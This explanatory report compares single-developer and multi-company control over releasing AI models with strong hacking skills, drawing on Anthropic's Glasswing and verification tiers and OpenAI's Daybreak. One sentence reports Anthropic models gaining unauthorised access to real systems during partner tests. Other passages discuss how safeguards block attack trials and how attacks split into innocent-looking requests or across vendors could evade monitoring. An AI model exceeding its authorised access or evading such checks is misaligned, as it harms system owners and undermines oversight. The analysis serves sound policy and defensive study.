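# Industry coordination and single-developer control in the release of powerful AI tools

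## What has to be decided when a powerful AI tool is released?

AI companies can keep a model in-house, publish it for anyone to download, or choose something in between. For most models the choice is commercial. It becomes a matter of public safety when a model has a skill that could do serious damage, because someone then has to decide who may use it, under what safeguards and for how long. Usually the company that trained the model decides alone, which is called single-developer control.

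The alternative is a multi-vendor programme, in which several companies, including rival AI developers, share rules, staff, money or decisions. Its supporters think it would hold up better when something goes wrong. In a paper for the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital programme, four Comcast employees argue that early access to the strongest models should follow public rules that many parties have debated, however well-meaning the individual developer. Comcast runs a large communications network, so it has a stake in who gets early access. Nearly all the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where developers have faced this choice in practice since the spring of 2026. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) forecasts similar dynamics in biology and in AI research itself.

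### Why one model serves attackers and defenders alike

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and it is called a zero-day while the software's makers don't know about it. Finding one involves reading code, guessing where it might break and testing the guess, whether the goal is to fix the flaw or exploit it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls, among other things. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have crashed any OpenBSD machine remotely just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed the flaw. A criminal who found it with the same model could have kept it secret and used it to crash firewalls.

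Attackers and defenders both look for flaws, and both also want exploits, the working code that turns a flaw into an attack. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that a working exploit proves that a flaw matters and helps defenders decide which flaws to fix first. So a developer cannot simply train the dangerous skills out of a model, but it may be able to shift the balance somewhat towards defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest training models on skills that favour the defender, such as automated patching or keeping an inventory of an organisation's systems.

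It is unclear how much attackers gain when software flaws become easier to find, because they still have to turn a flaw into a working attack. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered five to seven million dollars for iPhone zero-days. Pesoli and colleagues interpret this as the price of an exclusive, reliable way in, which takes far more work than finding a bug. Attackers also have other routes. In the 2025 Verizon figures that Pesoli and colleagues cite, intruders got in through a software flaw in 20% of breaches and through abused credentials in 22%. Easier bug-finding will therefore not cause a proportional rise in break-ins, though software flaws account for enough breaches to be a serious concern.

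### The release choices

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options into six levels, from a model that nobody outside the company can access to one whose components are all public. For a model with dangerous capabilities, the practical choices are withholding it, restricting who can use it, releasing it publicly with safeguards, or publishing its weights.

A developer that withholds a model uses it only inside the company. Outsiders cannot misuse the model unless they steal it, but defenders cannot benefit from it either. A hostile state could then build or steal a comparable model and use it to attack organisations that had no chance to prepare. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders the advantage, calls this danger "offensive overhang".

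Gated release means making a model available only to users its developer has approved. The developer normally hosts the model, so it can monitor those users and revoke their access. Solaiman noted that unapproved people can still get in if an approved user shares a screen or a password. Ee and Kraprayoon describe how gated release gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. From past trends, they estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about eight months. They also list drawbacks, which are that useful models reach the market late, outsiders cannot check claims about a model they cannot try, and organisations without access fall behind those with it.

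In a public release with safeguards, anyone can use the model, and filters block the most dangerous requests or answers. This is hard to do well because a request to probe a server for weaknesses looks much the same whether it comes from the server's owner or an attacker, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker also obstructs the owner. Developers can deal with this by letting some users apply for access with fewer blocks, as security professionals can under a programme that Anthropic expanded on 6 October 2026.

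The most open of these choices is to publish the weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Anyone can then download and run the model, which is called an open-weight model. The developer of a hosted model can monitor it, update its safeguards, investigate abuse and shut it down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can remove the safety mechanisms and pass it on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this an irreversibility dilemma. Open weights also allow private use and independent audits and reduce dependence on a few suppliers, benefits that *MAIAM* acknowledges even though it opposes open weights for the most capable systems. Pesoli and colleagues add that defenders cannot safely rely on a handful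 of companies for tools they need every day. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) seeks a compromise, with tiers of openness that depend on what developers have shown to be safe.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, but one that starts with restricted access can always make the model more open later. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

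### How a flaw travels from discovery to an installed fix

Much of the software at stake is open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse the code. Maintainers, often volunteers, review changes to these projects, fix problems and publish releases. Products and systems that use a project's code are downstream of it, and must adopt each fix after the original, or upstream, project releases it.

The usual way to handle a flaw is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means reporting it privately and publishing it only when a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The practice began in the late 1980s at CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into six phases. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* covers the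 maintainer's role.

The process starts with a finder, who may be a lone researcher or a company running a model over somebody's code. The finder privately reports a candidate, meaning a suspected flaw that may not be real, to the maintainer. If the maintainer doesn't answer, or if the same flaw affects many products, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in and deal with all the parties.

The maintainer should acknowledge the report within a day or two and then check it, because the behaviour may be intended, or may be a bug that doesn't affect security. If the flaw is real, the maintainer and finder try to agree on an embargo, a period during which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. The length varies by organisation. A mailing list for Linux distributions allows at most 14 days, CERT/CC publishes after 45 and Google after 90. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure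 for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers 90 days for anything the company reports before 1 January 2027. For later reports, Anthropic aims for 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

The next step is to fix the flaw. *Vulnerability management in Linux distributions* (2023) explains that the fix usually comes from the upstream developers, who know the code best. Maintainers work on it in private because an attacker who watched a public test could work out the flaw, but this means fewer people check the patch. If cloud companies or distributors depend on the project, the maintainer may warn them under embargo, one to thirty working days ahead, so that they can test the patch.

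On the agreed day, the maintainer publishes the new release and a notice describing the flaw. Attackers can then compare the old and new code to see what changed. OpenSSF estimates that holding back the technical details helps for a few days at most, while Anthropic normally waits 30 days so users have time to update. These judgements are hard to reconcile, and models that read code well should make the shorter estimate more realistic.

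A fix protects people only once it is installed on their machines. Downstream companies have to build it into their products, and administrators have to install it, often after testing it themselves. They have reason to be careful. Ee and Kraprayoon mention the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024.

In one programme, maintainers had fixed far fewer flaws than had been reported to them. Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that by 2 November 2026 its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, responded to 3,635 and fixed 629 of the flaws, about one in eight of those reported. Many machines may still lack the published fixes. Some gap is expected because fixes always trail reports. Most candidates had not been reviewed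 by an outside firm, and 3,225 of the reports were sent without that check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also lowered its totals that month because many reports duplicated one another.

Pesoli and colleagues explain the gap with a simple cost model. The cost of one accepted fix includes running the model, checking its candidates, including false ones, preparing the patch, and the maintainer's time for review and release. Cheaper model runs reduce only the first of these costs, because the others are mostly hours of skilled work. Models can save some of those hours by drafting tests and patches, but the maintainer still has to read what is submitted.

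### What a software foundation does

Many open-source projects belong to a software foundation, typically a non-profit that gives them a legal home, holds their money and runs shared services. The foundation does not usually write the code, and it has little power to order a volunteer to fix something. The Eclipse Foundation's *EF Security Training Part 2 Section 3 Coordinated disclosures and embargoes* (2025) tells maintainers that they can call on the foundation's security team as a coordinator, which is useful when a finder insists that something is a flaw and the developers disagree. OpenSSF writes guides, and its *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers flaws that it finds in other people's projects. Foundations also give a large company a single point of contact for thousands of separate projects. In April 2026 Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two open-source security efforts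 through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

### What "industry coordination" can mean

People use the phrase "industry coordination" for arrangements that have little in common. Sometimes they mean an access coalition, a group of organisations that receive one developer's restricted model. Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations, but Anthropic alone controls access. Anthropic also sets the rules that members follow. Quartz (2026) reported in May that the company had decided partners could start sharing their findings with outsiders.

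Industry coordination sometimes means that many organisations share the work of fixing the flaws that AI models find. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes at least five such efforts, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites. Pooling engineers and money can get more flaws fixed, but it gives the members no say over who may use the model that found them.

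Coordination can also mean that several developers agree on when to release a model and to whom. Only this kind would prevent one company from making the decision alone. It also asks the most of the participants, since each would have to let competitors influence the launch of its own product. Anthropic and OpenAI run separate access programmes, and each has its own rules for reporting flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's rules are in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might one day take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but that suggestion doesn't include giving the body a vote on releases.

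A repair programme that fixes a thousand flaws shows that companies can share engineers, but it doesn't show whether they could also agree to hold back a profitable model.

### What a robust arrangement has to survive

To call an arrangement robust is to say that it keeps working when something goes wrong. Five failures are worth testing any arrangement against.

- A mistaken release. The developer underestimates what the model can do, or overestimates its safeguards, and lets too many people use it. With a hosted model it can reverse the mistake, at least for the future.
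- A leak. Someone passes on the weights, a password or the details of a flaw under embargo. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer had opened a hosted version. *Asymmetry by Design* adds that the approved defenders themselves become valuable targets.
- An interruption of access. Defenders come to depend on a model and then lose it, because the developer withdraws it, changes the terms or suffers an outage. The power to cut off an attacker is also the power to cut off a hospital.
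- A biased choice of users. The gatekeeper favours the organisations it knows or sells to. Ee and Kraprayoon found the first Glasswing group tilted towards large American firms, and IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the think tank where Kraprayoon works, notes that federal agencies and infrastructure operators seem less involved.
- Flaws that someone finds and nobody fixes. Each one is a secret that more and more people hold, and an attacker with a similar model may find it independently.

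Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If several companies hold the same model, or several teams know of the same flaws, defenders can keep working when one company or team drops out. But CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely as more parties join an embargo and as it lasts longer.

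## How does one developer control access, and what has that achieved?

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models is the fullest example so far of one company controlling access to a tool of this kind. The company started in April 2026 with a list of partners it had picked. By October, anyone who regularly did security work could apply for access. OpenAI has built a similar system with different checks.

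### From a partner list to an application form

Project Glasswing had eleven launch partners, mostly companies that supply technology other products depend on: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, NVIDIA, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to them and to the 40-odd other organisations. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

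On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It selected organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Power, water and healthcare, which were underrepresented in the first group, were better represented in the second. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

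Anthropic also said in its June announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. But neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough to open Mythos to the public, so it limited access to a list of about 200 names as a stopgap.

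In August the company tried a different way of reaching more people. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) starts from the idea that the risk is highest when users can prompt the model directly. A customer who receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch or a security alert, has much less to abuse. So Anthropic put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside its code-scanning product and began working with security companies to put it inside theirs. It had already released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that blocked security work an attacker could also use.

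Until 6 October, Anthropic ran two access schemes. Glasswing gave a chosen group access to Mythos, while the Cyber Verification Program let vetted security teams use the company's weaker Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. In its latest redesign, Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

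### Who gets through the gate

People without approval can still use the public models to review their own code, look for flaws in it and patch known problems. The filters may interrupt them if they analyse malware or test whether an exploit works. The table shows what each tier adds under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as of early December.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | Main checks | Target for a decision |
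|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, with no default cap on users | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, multi-factor login | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Business verification, evidence of a working test team, background checks, company-controlled devices | Two weeks, recently longer |
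| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Red Team security controls and more, plus a review with the US government | None |

Applicants for the middle tier must provide fairly concrete evidence. An established testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public catalogue. A smaller firm needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report or client reference from the past 12 months. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. However, Anthropic relies on the applicant's word that many of the security controls are in place, and its software enforces only a few directly. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, for example,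 all its workspaces lose their extra access until it is back within the limit.

The blocks also vary by tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* describes filters that still stop Red Team users in real time from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. Anthropic prohibits some acts in every tier, including extortion, election interference and attacks that knock a service offline. A prohibition in the terms is weaker than a filter because Anthropic can enforce it only after noticing a breach.

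By default, everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and people at the company may review what its automated systems flag. Organisations that already had an exemption from data retention for Mythos or Fable can keep that exemption within the programme for internal use. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, which does not yet support human review of flags, the programme is open only to organisations with such an exemption. Anthropic therefore currently has the least visibility into how some of its most trusted customers use the models. It plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage that they control, using a system it calls Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

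The US government and Anthropic jointly review every new application for Specialized Access, the top tier. At one point the government ordered the suspension of all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a fresh review for the models they were already using. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons an organisation might be refused, including a legal environment in which somebody could compel it to hand over its access and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. Outside the top tier, Anthropic's staff make these judgements about foreign law and national security.

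Approval under the programme covers only an organisation's own systems, so a company that wants to use Claude on a customer's behalf needs separate permission for each service. In October Anthropic accepted applications only for services in which the applicant's own staff operate the model. By early December it also accepted applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but it still excluded products that let customers prompt the model freely.

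### What the tier test measured

Anthropic tested the tiers by setting Claude Opus 5.5 to work on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The model attempted each challenge five times under each setting, which makes 50 trials per setting. Help Net Security reported these results:

- Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt.
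- Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 trials at some point, and the other four succeeded.
- Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards. The rate was 68% under Red Team Access, so the restrictions at that level have almost no effect on the model's success rate.

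This is reasonable evidence that the settings work as designed. An unapproved user who asks the public model to run an attack fails, and a defender with the lowest level of approval rarely completes one. The filters stopped 46 of the 50 trials, and the other four all ended in a completed operation. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, a user who kept trying would have a better than even chance of succeeding within nine attempts. That probably overstates the danger, because the four successes may all have come from one or two unusual challenges, and someone who triggers a filter eight times ought to attract notice. With only ten challenges, the true rate could be much higher or lower than 8%.

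The benchmark also does not measure how often approved users are blocked from work that their tier allows, which Anthropic warns may still happen. The published results do not show what happens when a determined person splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* also notes that this was Anthropic's own evaluation, not an independent audit.

I would put most weight on the result for Red Team Access, where no trial hit a block.

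The filters did nothing at that level, so safety there depends on choosing the right people and monitoring what they do. The test begins after the approval decision, so it does not measure whether Anthropic can tell a real testing firm from a good imitation, or how quickly it would notice a stolen account.

### How many flaws, and who counted them

CNA reported that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, have so far been rated high or critical. Punto Informatico reported more than 9,300 patches.

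Nobody outside the programme can calculate the share of flaws that have been patched. ETV Bharat reported that fewer than half of the responses included the number of flaws the organisation had patched, often because the work was still going on. Dividing patches by flaws gives about 7%, but the true share could be several times higher.

"Verified" covers two different procedures. Outside security firms had probably confirmed the 5,500 open-source flaws. The 129,000 come from a survey in which partners reported on their own systems and did not all sort their findings the same way. A company is well placed to know whether a bug in its own product is real, but it may count ten variants of one mistake as ten flaws or define "critical" broadly, and a survey would not reveal either.

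Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater, because only some partners supplied data. Punto Informatico attributed the data to 33 organisations and ETV Bharat to 33 reports, which may not be the same thing. About 200 organisations had joined by June. If 33 of them supplied data and the rest found as much on average, the total would be about six times the reported one, so "at least five" looks like a similar extrapolation. The estimate would be too high if the partners that found the most were also the most likely to supply data, or if those that joined in June had found less by July.

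Outsiders can check the open-source part more closely because Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has followed the ledger since the spring. In September, he counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had since added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes, bringing the total number of fixes to 217. Garrity called this a staggering failure.

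The figure of 217 fixes is too low to judge the programme by. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 fixes on the same date, and Garrity himself traced 442 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue to Anthropic's work. The ledger also omits repairs that partners made to their own products, where most of the reported flaws were. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, wrongly repeated the number as the result of Glasswing as a whole. Garrity's point about the trend is harder to dismiss, since on any of these counts far more flaws have been found than repaired.

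He also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that coordinated disclosure worked and users installed the fixes in time. The count is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because there is no comparable group of flaws that Anthropic found and left unprotected.

The security writer Bruce Schneier raised a more basic objection in June, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company withheld the details and asked the public to trust it. Anyone running the programme would have to follow normal disclosure practice, as Anthropic did, but an independent reviewer could examine the records in confidence. Because a single developer is in charge, the company that reports the success also decides who may see the evidence.

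It is even less clear how much restricting access contributed to these results. A strong model will find flaws for any competent defender who can run it, whether one company or ten approved the access. The restriction was supposed to give defenders more time, but nobody can count the attacks it prevented. Defenders can also fix flaws without a restricted model. Techzine reported that users of Claude Security, a scanning product then built on the less capable Opus 4.7, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Those users were business customers with a tool made for scanning code, so they could act on what they found.

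### OpenAI's version of the gate

OpenAI started earlier, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It widened the program in April, when it offered approved users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests. Its added skills included taking apart compiled programs to look for malware, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. OpenAI also gave the model to government institutes in the United States and Britain to test its abilities and safeguards, as VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* reported, but it still decided who could use the model.

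Daybreak, a wider package, followed in June. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists its original parts, including a cyber model, a code-scanning agent and a scheme for security companies that want to build on OpenAI's models. Trusted Access became the part that controls who gets access. On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attack testing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

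A few days earlier OpenAI had delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities. It later released Astra with standard safeguards for ordinary customers and with fewer refusals for organisations approved for Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue usually makes no difference to Astra, but it reduces refusals on some less capable models. On 21 November only Red customers could use the version of Astra with fewer refusals, and OpenAI was working on extending access. By 30 November Blue users could also use it if their organisation already had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires Red plus a further approval.

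OpenAI's checks on individuals are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. An applicant for Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, proof of identity and a physical security key, a small device that confirms logins so that a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. Organisations describe their security work and capabilities, and may have to supply further proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last test is vague and leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval. Neither company lets individuals apply for its attack-testing tiers.

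Both companies decide alone in most cases, and both offer limited ways to challenge a decision. A Daybreak user whose plainly defensive request is blocked can send OpenAI's support team the error message and a short description of the task. An organisation that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Neither company's access rules describe an appeal to anyone outside the company. A wrong refusal is a nuisance for a researcher who wants to try a new tool, but a hospital's security team could lose hours it needs to respond to an attack.

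### The case for a single gatekeeper

The best argument for letting one company decide is speed. Anthropic had partners working on Mythos Preview before the public knew the model existed. It added 150 organisations eight weeks after the launch and rebuilt the scheme four months after that. A group of rival developers would first have had to agree on who qualifies, whose security standards apply and who pays. If Anthropic was right in June that others would catch up in 6 to 12 months, three months of negotiation would have used up between a quarter and a half of the time that restricting access was meant to provide.

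A single gatekeeper also makes it clear who is responsible. When an approved user turns out to be a criminal, regulators, customers and journalists know which company let that person in. In a joint programme, each member could blame the group's vote. The company that trained the model also knows most about its weaknesses, and can change a filter the same day without asking anyone. But knowing who is responsible helps only if somebody can hold the company to account. At present each developer writes the rules, applies them and publishes the results, with governments involved only at certain points.

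Single-developer control also limits security risks, because every extra organisation that holds a model's weights or can approve users is another target for thieves and spies. If one developer keeps the weights and others only send requests, a break-in at a partner may expose an account but not the model, and the developer can close the account. Single control still leaves some risk. Unauthorised people did get into Mythos Preview, and customers can reach the models through several companies' cloud services, whose security also matters. A shared programme would have these weaknesses too, and would add others.

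Monitoring is the strongest technical argument for single-developer control. An attack that looks innocent one request at a time may be obvious to someone who sees all the requests together. A single developer can link requests across accounts and compare them with past abuse. If several companies each approved users and kept their own records, each might see only part of the attack. Pooling the records would solve that, but it would also give rivals the details of a customer's unpatched flaws.

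That advantage applies only within one company's service. An attacker can already split the work between Claude and GPT, and someone Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI the same day. Neither company's access rules provide for warning the other.

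## Why might several developers be more robust than one?

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it wrote that "No one organization can solve these cybersecurity problems alone" and listed other AI developers, software companies, researchers, maintainers and governments as having essential roles. In the same announcement, it invited other AI companies to help set standards and suggested an independent body to run such projects.

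No company employs enough engineers to repair the world's software, so few people would dispute this argument about workload. The case for sharing control of a model, or at least for having more than one developer to turn to, depends on four further claims.

- Other companies would catch a developer's mistaken belief that a model is safe to release. The theory comes from three philosophers, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.
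- An agreement would relieve developers of the pressure to release before their rivals do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed this problem while working at OpenAI.
- Defenders who can use two developers' models can keep working when one becomes unavailable. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, gave other leaders a similar warning about relying on American models.
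- Different models find different flaws. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, note that many researchers take the benefits of using several models for granted, and put the assumption to the test.

Most of these claims rely on the fact that things that fail independently rarely all fail at once, so they depend heavily on whether AI developers fail independently. The probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

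### Mistaken releases

Bostrom and his co-authors describe the unilateralist's curse, which can arise in groups where any member can take a step that affects everybody. In one of their hypothetical cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think it is too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. None of the scientists is selfish, but each person's judgement contains some error, and the most optimistic person ends up deciding for everyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the curse applies to the leading AI companies even if their motives are purely altruistic.

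Suppose five developers have comparable models that nobody should release yet, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe. The probability that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one releases its model. For n developers, each with an error rate of p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If only one company had such a model, the risk would be 10%. Having several developers is therefore worse than having one if each decides for itself. But if they vote, and a release needs the agreement of three of the five, at least three must make the same mistake at the same time. The chance of that is about 0.9%.

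In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent estimates the value of going ahead, with a typical error of one unit. If the true value is −1 and agents go ahead whenever their estimate is positive, a lone agent wrongly does so about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Agents can reduce this risk without a vote if each requires a higher estimate before going ahead. Under the model's assumptions, the best threshold is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. A developer that knows three rivals face the same choice should therefore be much more cautious than one acting alone, even if it never speaks to them.

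Another remedy is to let one member decide for the group. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the bias because the most optimistic person no longer gets their way automatically. This strengthens the case for a single gatekeeper only if the others defer to it, and no rival has agreed to let Anthropic decide when to release the rival's models.

The 0.9% figure depends on the five developers making their mistakes independently. If half of each developer's 10% risk instead comes from a common cause, such as a standard test that misses a dangerous skill, and the rest is independent, the chance that a majority wrongly approves rises from 0.9% to about 5%. The chance that at least one developer releases on its own falls from 41% to about 28%, because the mistakes tend to happen together. If the five always made the same mistakes, both figures would be 10%,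 and voting would make no difference.

Failures at different developers probably have some common causes. Developers that hire the same outside tester, for example, are exposed to the same mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all during tests built by the same partner.

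The models themselves also make similar mistakes. Kim's team compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This could be a problem if developers use one model to check another. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

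A majority can even do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and a majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Unlike the models in that vote, the people who decide on releases can ask questions and change their minds. But giving every company an equal vote would still lose some of what a developer knows about its own model.

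A vote also has to bind the developers who lose it. If four of the five developers accept the result and the fifth releases whenever it thinks its own model is safe, the chance of a mistaken release rises from 0.9% to just over 10%, which is no better than having a single developer. With two holdouts it is about 19%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* discusses a country that wants to vote on a climate-engineering project but will go ahead whatever the result, and suggests that the others might fairly exclude it from the vote. Excluding a company would not stop it from releasing its model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles the industry body that inspects American nuclear plants.

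It is also unclear who should vote. If only companies with a dangerous model vote, those that decided not to build one have no say, and the voters will tend to be the companies that were keenest on such models. The people whose systems would be attacked have no say either.

Too much caution is also dangerous. If every member can veto a release, the most pessimistic member decides. Suppose that a release would do more good than harm and that each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it. A unanimity rule would block it 41% of the time. Defenders who need the tool could go without it for months while attackers build their own.

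Something similar happened on a smaller scale within Glasswing. Tews (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, reports that the partners had asked for strict confidentiality because they feared their findings would help attackers. Anthropic relaxed the rule in May because it had come to see secrecy as the greater risk. Tews uses this to argue that industry should lead and government should follow. But a single company changed the rule, and the partners might well have kept it if they had voted.

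Another objection to group decisions comes from history. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that mavericks have often been responsible for progress, and that Daniel Ellsberg, had he followed their principle, might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, emphasizes their admission. Acting alone can also help everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that if one state solved a safety problem and shared the answer, others would probably adopt it. The same should be true of a company that invents a better filter.

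These objections are weaker when a mistake is permanent, so if rivals accepted a joint vote on only one kind of decision, it would best be used for deciding whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

### The pressure to go first

So far this section has assumed that every developer is trying to do the right thing. Askell and colleagues consider companies driven only by profit, a worst case that they do not think is realistic. A company that cuts its spending on safety can launch sooner. Its rivals then have a reason to cut theirs, and the companies may all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

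This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, even though both would do better if they cooperated. The table shows made-up payoffs for one company, where higher is better.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 0 |
| Company releases early | 4 | 1 |

If the rival waits, the company earns 4 by releasing early and 3 by waiting. If the rival releases early, the company earns 1 by releasing early too and 0 by waiting. So the company releases early whatever it expects the rival to do. The rival reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3.

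Companies can avoid this outcome if the payoffs or their expectations of each other change. Suppose customers distrust rushed launches, so that going first earns only 2. Waiting is then better for a company that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to wait too. Askell and her colleagues identify five things that help: trust that others will cooperate, a bigger gain from cooperating, a smaller loss for a company that waits alone, a smaller reward for going first while others wait, and a bigger shared loss if no one cooperates. A joint programme could help with several of these, for example by letting companies see each other's safety tests or by penalising members that break the rules. The companies would still compete on price and quality.

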